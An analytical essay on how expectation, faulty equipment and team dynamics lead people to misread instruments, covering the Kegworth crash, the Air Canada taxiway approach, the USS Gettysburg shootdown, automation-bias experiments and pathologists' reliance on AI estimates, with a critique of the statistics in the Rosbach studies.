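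Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, could not establish why the first officer identified the right-hand engine as the faulty one. The left engine's readings fluctuated as it surged, but they were fairly steady for six seconds between the second and third surges, and he may have looked only then. If so, he read the instruments correctly, but at a moment when the fault was less apparent. He had also been flying the aircraft until the commander took over, and so had been paying less attention to the engine instruments. He could not remember afterwards what he had seen.

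The commander's stated reason was that he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from the right engine. That was roughly true of other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 some of the cabin air comes from the left engine. Trimble doubted that this reasoning had much influence on the commander in the few seconds before he acted, and thought it more likely that he had trusted the first officer. The commander may have worked out the reason later and sincerely remembered it as the one he had acted on.

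The left engine's vibration gauge reached the top of its scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot seems to have noticed. They may have expected the gauge to be unreliable, since vibration gauges on older jets were, and many pilots had learned to disregard them. The commander seems to have known their reputation, and his training on the 737 had not drawn his attention to how much better the new ones were. The display also made the reading easy to miss, because the pointer was a small light next to a more prominent oil reading in the same colour. The pilots had learned about the new instruments on a one-day course without a simulator.

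Trimble blamed the wrong diagnosis mainly on haste, because both pilots acted before they had positive evidence of which engine had failed. He also found that passengers and cabin crew had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody had told the pilots.

The shuddering stopped when the first officer closed the right throttle by hand. The pilots had disconnected the automatic throttle just before, and Trimble thought that this was probably what allowed the left engine to stop surging. The coincidence was therefore much likelier than it seemed, but he wrote that it would have taken an exceptional crew to question the apparent connection. Invented figures can illustrate why it was convincing. If throttling back a faulty engine stops the shuddering nine times in ten, and throttling back a healthy one appears to stop it once in 20, the likelihood ratio is 18. Pilots who had thought either engine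 equally likely to be at fault should then be about 95% sure that they had picked the faulty one.

#### Was it a fixation error?

Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described fixation error in 1990. The person's first assessment is typically reasonable given what she knows at the time. They distinguished three forms. In "this and nothing else", the person holds on to one explanation. In "everything but that", she considers several explanations but never the correct one. In "everything is OK", she does not believe there is a problem.

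The instruments at Kegworth already contradicted the pilots' initial assessment when they made it, and a longer look would probably have shown them the mistake. This first mistake therefore does not fit the pattern of a sound assessment that later events made wrong.

The pilots' later behaviour fits better. They kept the wrong assessment for about 18 minutes, and after the shuddering stopped they behaved as though everything was OK. The commander said the engine seemed to be running all right. The vibration gauge and the erratic fuel flow were evidence that he was wrong, but the more noticeable signs all suggested he was right. The smoke cleared after they shut down the right engine, and the left engine responded when he later increased its power.

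He also tried to reconsider about seven minutes after the vibration began, saying, "Now what indications did we actually get?" A radio message interrupted him, and he never returned to the question. By then the gauge had fallen from its maximum, so even a careful look might not have changed his mind. The gauge rose to its maximum again during the approach, four minutes before the engine failed, and neither pilot mentioned it.

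The Kegworth crew therefore made a fixation error, in the sense that they did not revise a wrong assessment when they had the evidence to do so. But the crash is a weak example of people rejecting evidence because it conflicts with a belief, since the pilots do not seem to have taken in the contrary readings, and the evidence they did take in was misleading.

### A taxiway taken for a runway

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 carrying 140 people was approaching San Francisco. Its pilots were cleared to land on the right-hand of two parallel runways, but they lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting to take off. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) findings.

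San Francisco's airport had closed the left-hand runway that night and turned off its lights. The pilots had a notice of the closure before they left Toronto, but the captain said they gave it little weight because they expected to land before it took effect. Neither remembered it on the approach. They expected to see two lit runways and to land on the right-hand one. With the left runway dark, the right-hand strip of lights was the taxiway. The captain had flown there many times and had never seen the left runway unlit.

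In this case no instrument showed the crew their error. A radio guidance system would have shown that they were off to one side, but on this approach they had to tune it by hand, which no other approach in the airline's A320 database required. The first officer missed the step, and the captain did not check it. The crew misread the view through the windscreen, a mistake that might have been harder to make with a working display for comparison.

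At 300 feet the captain saw lights across what he took to be the runway, and the crew asked the controller whether it was clear. The controller said that nobody else was on the runway. He was right, but the crew were approaching a different strip, and his answer seemed to confirm that it was empty. Twenty seconds after asking, the pilots increased power to climb away. They had passed over the first airliner at 100 feet and came within 60 feet of the ground over the second. Both pilots said later that they had sensed, in the captain's words, that "things were not adding up", but had never seen the aircraft below them.

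These pilots revised their view in time, so they did not make a fixation error. Their expectation shaped what they took the lights to be, but it did not stop them from noticing that something was wrong. It is hard to say more about when each pilot began to doubt, because the airline did not save the voice recording before the recorder wrote over it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was that the crew were unaware of the closure after an ineffective review of the notices. It listed expectation only as a contributing factor, along with fatigue, poor teamwork, the untuned guidance system and the way the airline presented information. The crew of a Boeing 737 that landed four minutes earlier said the taxiway lights had looked like a runway to them too, but they landed in the right place because they were following their aircraft's lateral guidance.

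### When an automated aid is silent or wrong

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured how often people miss what is on a display. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and other indicators were always accurate.

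Of the 100 events, the aid was silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The table gives the average results.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | not applicable |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

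Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet the aid improved their performance overall, because it was right so often. If they had relied on it just as much when it failed more often, it would have begun to do more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five.

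Exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain these errors, since the students believed that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They seem to have relied on its announcements to know when to look at the gauges, even though they thought it fairly unreliable. Skitka suggests that people who follow a wrong instruction may not look for other information, or may see it and give it less weight than the machine's advice. Button presses alone can't show which happened. Undergraduates at a desk may also behave differently from pilots, who have years of practice at checking one instrument against another.

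### Looking without taking in

Researchers have used eye-trackers, which can show whether someone looked at an instrument, to study how pilots follow the modes of an autopilot. These modes can hold an altitude, climb to a new one or follow a programmed route. Short labels on the main flight display show which mode is active, and some modes change without any action by the pilot. In a study with Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens, Mumaw (2000) asked whether pilots lose track of the active mode because they scan the display poorly or because they don't know what the system should be doing.

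Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a difficult one-hour scenario in a simulator. They watched basic figures such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected, or to notice when the autopilot changed modes by itself.

The researchers also put labels on the display that made no sense or did not suit the situation. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, recalls that a number of pilots looked directly at these labels without expressing surprise or doing anything about them. This is good evidence that people can look at a display without realizing it is wrong, but weaker evidence that expectation was the reason. The study also found gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the more complex modes, so some may not have been surprised because they didn't know which label to expect.

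Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a pilot can also be aware of something without looking straight at it. An eye-tracker therefore can't prove whether a pilot noticed something.

Sarter reviews other experiments in which the problem was where pilots looked. In one, the airspeeds on the captain's and first officer's displays slowly drifted apart. The less time pilots spent looking at each other's displays, the longer they took to discover the fault, though the experiment had only six crews. In a French study of aborted landings, a pilot who was busy entering settings climbed well past his target altitude of 2,500 feet. Although he had no evident reason to prefer a wrong figure, he did not notice the error on his display or react when his colleague called out that they were passing 3,000 feet.

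### Startle and surprise

Annemarie Landman and colleagues proposed a model in 2017 that separates startle from surprise. Startle is a brief, largely physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang, and a pilot may need only a few seconds to recover from it. Surprise comes from noticing that events do not match what one expected, and it can occur without a sudden, intense event. To recover from surprise, a pilot has to find a new explanation for what is happening, which is harder under stress.

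The Greek investigators thought the shock of a loud horn in the middle of a normal climb might have set off a practised response before either Helios pilot had worked out what the horn meant. If so, the pilots may have settled on an interpretation that matched what they had already done with the throttles.

In another experiment, Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a simulator, once with warning and once without. All had practised the procedure beforehand, but more of them had trouble following it when the stall was a surprise. The result shows that pilots can fail to use what they know when an event is unexpected. The researchers measured how well the pilots carried out the recovery, so the result does not show that they misread an instrument.

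An experiment by Vine and colleagues, which Sarter also reviews, is closer to instrument reading. Sixteen airline pilots had an engine fail just after take-off in a simulator, and the researchers recorded eye movements for 12 of them. Pilots who felt more threatened moved their eyes more and less predictably, were worse at ignoring irrelevant things, and flew less well. Their attention seems to have been scattered, whereas Easterbrook's idea that arousal reduces the number of cues people use would lead us to expect a narrow gaze. A pilot whose eyes jump about may miss a reading whether or not it fits what he expects. However, the researchers did not control how threatened each pilot felt, and weaker pilots may have had more reason to feel threatened.

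### Cues that were never there

In *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one event, the engine display showed a false fire message that no other instrument supported. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

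Many of the pilots resolved the contradiction without realising it. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed, but that they would have expected in a real fire. A later experiment found the same false memories in two-person crews.

This is the closest parallel in cockpit research to the men on the Vincennes who remembered an altitude their computer had not shown. But it is evidence about memory, because the pilots gave their accounts after the event. They may have seen the instruments correctly, or not looked at them at all, and later filled in readings that would have justified shutting down an engine. To show that expectation changes what someone sees, researchers need to record a response while the instrument is still in view.

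In an experiment published in 2020, Landman and colleagues had non-pilots fly a simulated aircraft in a banked turn by looking outside. The outside view then disappeared and an attitude indicator came on, which uses a moving horizon line to show which way an aircraft is tilting. Participants had to level the wings as fast as possible. When the indicator showed a tilt opposite to the one they had just been flying, they were much more likely to roll the wrong way.

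Some of them may have started to move the controls before they had read the indicator, which would be haste rather than misperception. Beginners also find a moving horizon ambiguous, because they can mistake the tilting line for the aircraft. Expectation can easily determine which way they see it. The Vincennes's consoles showed altitude as a number, which is much harder to misread in that way.

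## How one expectation spreads through a team

Cockpits and warships have several people watching the instruments partly so that one can catch another's mistake. This check failed at Kegworth, where the commander seems to have trusted the first officer's answer about which engine was damaged. A colleague who checks the instruments herself may still repeat the mistake if she expects the same thing for the same reason.

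### When a second reader helps

Suppose two people read the same display, and each misses a sign of danger with probability *p*. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ*, the correlation between their errors, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same signs. Independent readers would both miss *p*², and the rest comes from whatever their errors have in common. If each reader misses 10% of signs, independent readers both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5%, so the second reader catches only 45% of the signs that the first one missed, instead of 90%. The same formula gives the chance that both raise a false alarm, such as taking a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

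Two people who hear the same briefing can make the same errors without speaking to each other. Suppose the briefing before a watch is misleading one night in ten. Each reader misses 55% of signs on those nights and 5% on other nights. Overall, each reader misses 10% of signs and both miss the same 3.25%, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25. If a third reader hears the same briefing, all three miss 1.7% of signs, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent.

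In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people working separately make independent errors. Twenty-seven students each worked from the same specification to write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs rarely failed in a million test cases, but they failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

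Sharing a machine can have a similar effect. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and colleagues again used simulated flights with an unreliable aid, this time to compare pairs of students with students working alone. The pairs missed events the aid failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as the students working alone did.

People in combat may share an expectation and also react to one another. On the night of 11 July 1943, American gunners at Gela in Sicily fired on American transport planes that arrived just after a German air raid. *Friend or Foe* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989) reports that the planes were showing the correct amber lights, but some units had not been told they were coming. General Eisenhower noted that two days of air attacks had conditioned the gunners to shoot on sight. The US Army's official history describes a single machine gun opening fire, followed within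 minutes by guns all over the beachhead. Each gunner could then take his neighbours' fire as further evidence of an enemy. *Friend or Foe* concludes that the gunners saw what they expected, but they may instead have seen planes they couldn't identify and fired on very little evidence.

### The USS Gettysburg fires on returning jets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg is the same class of ship as the Vincennes and also uses the Aegis system. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year after the shootdown, which Marine Corps Times describes in detail.

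The cruiser's crew had little practice working with the rest of the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

The ship had also had weeks of intermittent faults in its IFF equipment and in Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions and identities. Crew members quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* said IFF sometimes displayed outdated information or failed to show Mode 5, the encrypted reply that only friendly forces can give.

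At about 5 p.m. Greenwich time (8 p.m. in the Red Sea) on 21 December, the carrier launched strikes on Yemen. The Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan them, and members of its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return. Link 16 then failed for about three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship missiles, so the crew had good reason to expect more. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

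A new shift took over in the combat information center of the cruiser Gettysburg as the jets were coming back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had a fault. People on board the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. When F/A-18 fighters appeared on the screens as "unknown", the watch team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

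The Gettysburg fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, which was early on 22 December in the Red Sea. The two men in the first jet watched one rise from the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them they ejected, and it destroyed their aircraft. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind a second F/A-18, and nobody died. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

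A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer on the strike group's staff had noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. But the officer in charge of the staff's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

### A false belief about the equipment

The investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief". In Marine Corps Times's account, the phrase refers to the belief that Link 16 and IFF were working properly, not the expectation of an attack.

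An operator's belief about whether the IFF system is working should change how much weight they give a missing reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a working system shows replies from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, it is only about twice as likely. An operator who starts out thinking a jet is ten times as likely as a missile should, after seeing no reply, put the probability of a missile at 83% if the system is working and 17% if it has the fault.

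An operator who wrongly trusts the system can therefore reason correctly from what she sees and still be fairly sure that it is a missile. Everyone else on the watch who trusts the system will reach the same conclusion, so a colleague's agreement adds little evidence. The belief that all the jets had landed made the mistake more likely, because it made a jet seem less likely before anyone looked for a reply.

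IFF and Link 16 may have had a fault in common, so checking one against the other might not have solved the problem. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an unofficial account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy released its report. He wrote that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position messages and reports from the electronic warfare operators could all get stuck in the same computer program. If he is right, one fault could disable three checks that looked independent to the crew.

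A similar belief contributed to an American air strike that killed five US soldiers and an Afghan soldier in Afghanistan in June 2014. The US Air Force's *Investigation report findings released* (2014) attributes the deaths to communication breakdowns and misunderstandings between ground forces and the crew of a B-1B bomber. The soldiers wore infrared strobes to mark themselves as friendly, but the bomber's targeting pod could not detect the strobes. The crew saw none and took this as evidence that the people below were the enemy.

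IFF also misled an operator on the Vincennes, who attached a real reply to the wrong aircraft, whereas the Gettysburg's watch saw no friendly reply and drew the wrong conclusion from its absence. The Vincennes's crew also falsely reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's computer had its altitude right. Nothing similar happened on the Gettysburg, whose screens really did show the jets as "unknown". The naval analyst Steven Wills, comparing the two ships for the American Homefront Project (2025), remarked that what people see on a screen can be deceptive, which fits the Gettysburg better than the Vincennes.

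### Equipment, training, fatigue and command

Faulty equipment probably did most to make the error possible. Eyer says the cruiser's missile system will not fire at a target that returns a valid Mode 5 reply, so a working IFF system would probably have prevented both shots. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. But crew members had known about the IFF failures for weeks, and faulty equipment does not explain why nobody told the new shift.

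U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with a lack of cohesion across the group. The lack of training helps explain why people misunderstood one another, though with a clear copy of the night's plan, the watch could have known when to expect the jets without any extra practice.

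Training can also teach crews to fire too soon. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) opens with an American Patriot platoon leader's complaint that so much happens at once in practice battles that "all it trains you to do is just react". In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq after classifying it as a missile. The complaint is one person's opinion about a different weapon from the Gettysburg's, but the Patriot battery's mistake closely resembles the one on the Gettysburg.

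There is less evidence that fatigue mattered. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand what was happening. Investigators did name fatigue as a factor in a later accident, in which the carrier lost a jet after sailors cut corners on maintenance, but that was a different crew. The Gettysburg fired after two in the morning, so people were probably tired, but this doesn't show that tiredness affected how they identified the jets, and some of them had only just come on duty.

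The investigators mostly blamed the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. They found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the accumulated risk. A captain is responsible for whatever his ship does, so the blame he receives is a poor guide to how much he contributed to the error.

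### Who knew that the jets were friendly

The investigators also found that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for intervening firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. This finding counts against the idea that faulty equipment made the error inevitable. But it describes the group as a whole, and no single person may have had enough information to be sure.

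Eyer's account suggests how the information was scattered. He says one operator on the cruiser received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar picked up the jet again, someone identified it as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

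Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the Navy's findings. If they are accurate, several people read their instruments correctly despite expecting an attack, and the failure was in getting that information to the captain.

Psychologists have often seen groups fail to combine what their members know. In "hidden profile" experiments, each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by pooling them. Li Lu and colleagues combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with scattered information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact. The groups with scattered information also spent much more of their discussion on facts that everyone already knew than on facts that only one member had. Most of these groups had time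 to talk, unlike the Gettysburg's watch.

A second reader who notices a mistake offers no protection if she does not get the message across. Two readers who each miss 10% of dangerous signs, independently of each other, will both miss the same 1% of signs. The second reader will notice the other 9% that the first misses, but if only half her warnings get through, another 4.5% will go uncorrected. The total is 5.5%, the same as for two readers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 but who always succeed in warning each other.

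### Shared reports, rank and confident voices

Hearing other people's conclusions can bring a group closer to agreement without making it more accurate. In a 2011 study, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as Switzerland's population density over several rounds. Students who saw one another's estimates between rounds moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. On a warship, an operator who hears "missile" before she looks at her console may likewise agree without adding any new evidence.

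People may also agree aloud with something they don't believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, students said which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. When one actor gave the right answer, the students made about a quarter as many of these errors. Many said afterwards that they had gone along to avoid standing out, so the experiments are better evidence about what people report than about what they see.

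Rank can make it harder to object. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew made errors. In 31 of them, someone failed to adequately monitor a colleague or challenge a mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, though captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. This suggests that first officers are less willing to correct a captain than captains are to correct a first officer. But captains may also take the controls when conditions are difficult, and the board did not count the flights on which a challenge prevented an accident.

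Two experiments with nurses suggest that deference depends heavily on the setting. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone nurses and tell them to give twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and let them consult colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the dose.

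Confidence is persuasive even when it is unjustified. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone asked people to compare two fictional financial advisers who were right equally often. Participants tended to prefer the adviser who expressed more certainty, although the other's confidence matched his record better. On a noisy circuit, this tendency could lead a team to believe a colleague who announces a missile over one who says the contact might be a jet.

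But confidence can be useful information. In 2010 Bahador Bahrami and colleagues had pairs of volunteers look separately for a faint target and then discuss any disagreement. Pairs whose members had similar ability did better than their better member alone, apparently because they could tell each other how sure they were. When one partner was much less able, the pair did worse than the better partner alone. The volunteers had each looked and decided before hearing the other's answer, and a watch team under attack may not have time to do that.

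In April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The Human Diver, a diving safety blog that draws on Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire*, says that the F-15 pilots had expected to find enemy helicopters and that IFF did not identify these as friendly. The lead pilot took them for Soviet-built Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", by which he later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as agreement. Deference to rank cannot easily explain the mistake, because the wingman was a lieutenant colonel and outranked the lead pilot, a captain. The wingman's rank may have made his answer more reassuring.

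People outside a team may notice its mistake more easily because they do not share its expectation. In September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed forces aligned with the Syrian government near Dayr az Zawr. According to Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*, the people conducting the strikes believed they were attacking Islamic State. They stopped after Russian officers telephoned to tell them whom they were hitting. The lawyer who noticed the friendly symbols during the Gettysburg shootdown may also not have shared the team's expectation, or may simply have looked at the right moment.

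### Shootdowns in 2026

American and allied forces have shot down US aircraft by mistake at least twice since the Navy released the Gettysburg report. On 4 December 2026, a US aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks. US Central Command's preliminary assessment, quoted in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026), describes a "highly dynamic operating environment" but does not explain the identification error. The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026) reports that a full investigation is under way and that the Pentagon will now use "Incorrect Targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The setting resembles the Gettysburg's, but it is not yet known what the crew that shot down the F-16 expected or saw.

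On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran. Press reports of the initial findings, summarised in Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*, suggest a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles, one at each jet. If so, the pilot may have made one mistaken identification and acted on it three times, in which case the three losses would be weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

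## Doctors and AI advice that matches their first opinion

Some doctors now use an AI as a second reader of scans and tissue samples. If the AI makes the same mistakes as the doctor, it catches few of them, and its agreement may increase the doctor's confidence in a wrong diagnosis. In guidance, Health Education England, a training body for the National Health Service (NHS), describes confirmation bias in this setting as uncritically accepting information from an AI when it agrees with the clinician's intuition. It uses the term rejection bias for dismissing AI advice without due consideration because it contradicts that intuition.

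Both biases are hard to demonstrate, because a doctor who ignores an AI will still agree with it whenever its advice happens to match her opinion. Researchers have to show that advice influences doctors more because it matches what they already think.

### How far advice moves a doctor

When a judgment is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice to detect a preference for advice that matches a person's first opinion. The weight of advice is how far the person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

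Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in an image are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 50%, and she settles on 42%, so the weight she gives the AI's estimate is (42 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 0.6. On another image she also starts at 30%, but the AI's estimate is 80% and she settles on 50%. She moves 20 points instead of 12, but the weight is only 20/50, or 0.4. If she did this consistently, it would suggest that she favours advice close to her own opinion.

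The weight can fall below 0 or above 1. If the AI's estimate is 50% and the pathologist lowers hers from 30% to 25%, the weight is −0.25. Some researchers change negative values to 0, which can distort the average. Others use a measure called reliance, which divides the distance she moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left between her estimate and the AI's. Reliance always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. The pathologist would score 5 / (5 + 25), or 0.17, as if she had moved slightly toward the AI.

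A doctor can be right to give less weight to AI advice that is far from her own estimate. If the AI is usually accurate but sometimes fails badly, a figure far from hers is more likely to be one of its failures. She goes wrong if she discounts it more than the AI's record justifies, or if she trusts a matching figure without allowing for the chance that she and the AI have made the same mistake.

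### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

In an analysis presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, Rosbach and colleagues looked for this bias in 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. The researchers later used the same experiment to study anchoring. Genetic tests need a minimum amount of tumour DNA, so if a pathologist overestimates the percentage, a test may miss a mutation and mislead the patient's doctors.

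The AI was a real image-recognition model, very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. It marked the cells it had counted and showed an example of each type. For half of the images in each round, a ten-second countdown ran and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. Experts could still answer after time ran out.

To study false confirmation, the researchers kept only cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points from the true figure. They then fitted a model separately for close and distant advice, predicting the final estimate from the first estimate and the AI's figure. The table gives the fitted weights, with standard errors in brackets.

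| | AI within 15 points of the first estimate | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Average reliance on the AI | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The AI's figure seemed to count for more than an expert's wrong first estimate when the two were close, and about the same when they were far apart. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the AI had triggered confirmation bias.

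#### Is the difference real?

The two weights on the AI differ by 0.17, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.18 if we treat the groups as independent. A difference this large could easily arise by chance, and the researchers did not test it.

The weights in the close group are uncertain partly because the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure are so similar. If they are 10 points apart, swapping the weights of 0.60 and 0.25 changes the predicted final estimate by only 3.5 points, so it is hard to separate their effects. In their 2026 paper on the same experiment, Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity can make such weights hard to interpret.

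The way cases were selected may also have caused some of the difference. Suppose the true figure is 50%, the AI says 50% and an expert first said 20%. If she moves to 46%, her answer counts as correct and the case is excluded, whereas it stays in if she moves only to 35%. The distant group therefore loses cases in which experts relied heavily on good advice.

In the close group, all three figures, including the AI's, had to be wrong in the same direction. If the truth is 50%, the expert first says 65% and the AI says 70%, then an expert who revises to 53% is excluded, while one who revises to 69% is kept. Both exclusions push the results towards the pattern the researchers expected.

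The higher reliance on close advice could be partly due to how reliance was scored. People can change their estimates even without advice, and nobody in this experiment repeated the task without the AI. Suppose an expert starts at 40% and ignores the AI, but her second estimate is equally likely to be 8 points above or below her first. Her average reliance score would be 0.55 if the AI's estimate was 50%, and 0.17 if it was 80%.

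Experts' higher confidence when the AI agrees with them may partly reflect how easy the images are. Experts and the AI probably agree more often on easy images, and people are more confident about those images whether or not an AI agrees with them.

#### What the countdown changed

Rosbach and colleagues found that average reliance on the AI was higher with the countdown (0.55) than without it (0.49), while their main measure of confirmation bias was lower. They had predicted that time pressure would strengthen the bias.

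That measure was the slope of a line relating two distances, the one from the first estimate to the AI's advice and the one from the AI's advice to the final estimate. The slope was 0.61 overall, 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The researchers took a positive slope as a sign that experts' final estimates were closer to the AI's advice when that advice was closer to their first estimates.

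But someone with no preference for matching advice would produce the same result. If she always gives the AI a weight of *w*, then

final estimate − advice = (1 − *w*) × (initial estimate − advice)

A constant weight of 0.39 on the AI's advice gives a slope of 0.61. Someone who ignored the AI would have a slope of 1, the highest of all. Rosbach and colleagues recognised that constant weights could explain the slope, so they also compared close and distant advice, but they did not repeat that comparison for the countdown.

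Read this way, the slopes correspond to weights of 0.44 with the countdown and 0.35 without it. The apparent fall in confirmation bias may be the rise in reliance measured in another way. The slopes also differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, so the fall itself is uncertain.

Either the sign of the slope or the paper's description of the distances is also wrong. The paper defines the distances as the AI's figure minus the first estimate, and the final estimate minus the AI's figure. With those definitions, the slope should be negative. A slope of +0.61 would mean that an expert who started at 30% and saw advice of 50% typically ended at about 62%, well beyond the AI's figure. The researchers probably reversed one of the subtractions, which would change the slope's sign but not its size.

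The experiment is weak evidence for a preference for matching advice. Its 28 participants came from an existing professional network, and after the exclusions the crucial group averaged fewer than three estimates per person.

### When the AI overturned a correct judgment

The 2026 analysis covered the opposite problem, in which an expert gives up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one method of DNA sequencing. Experts moved their estimates across that threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 consultations. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, and in the other 38, or 7% of all consultations, they abandoned a correct judgment.

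Such figures depend heavily on the denominator. The denominator for the 7% includes consultations where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. In the melanoma study by Wies and colleagues, physicians gave up a correct diagnosis in 44% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, but these errors made up only 4% of all their decisions. The 44% measures how susceptible the physicians were, and the 4% measures how often the error occurred.

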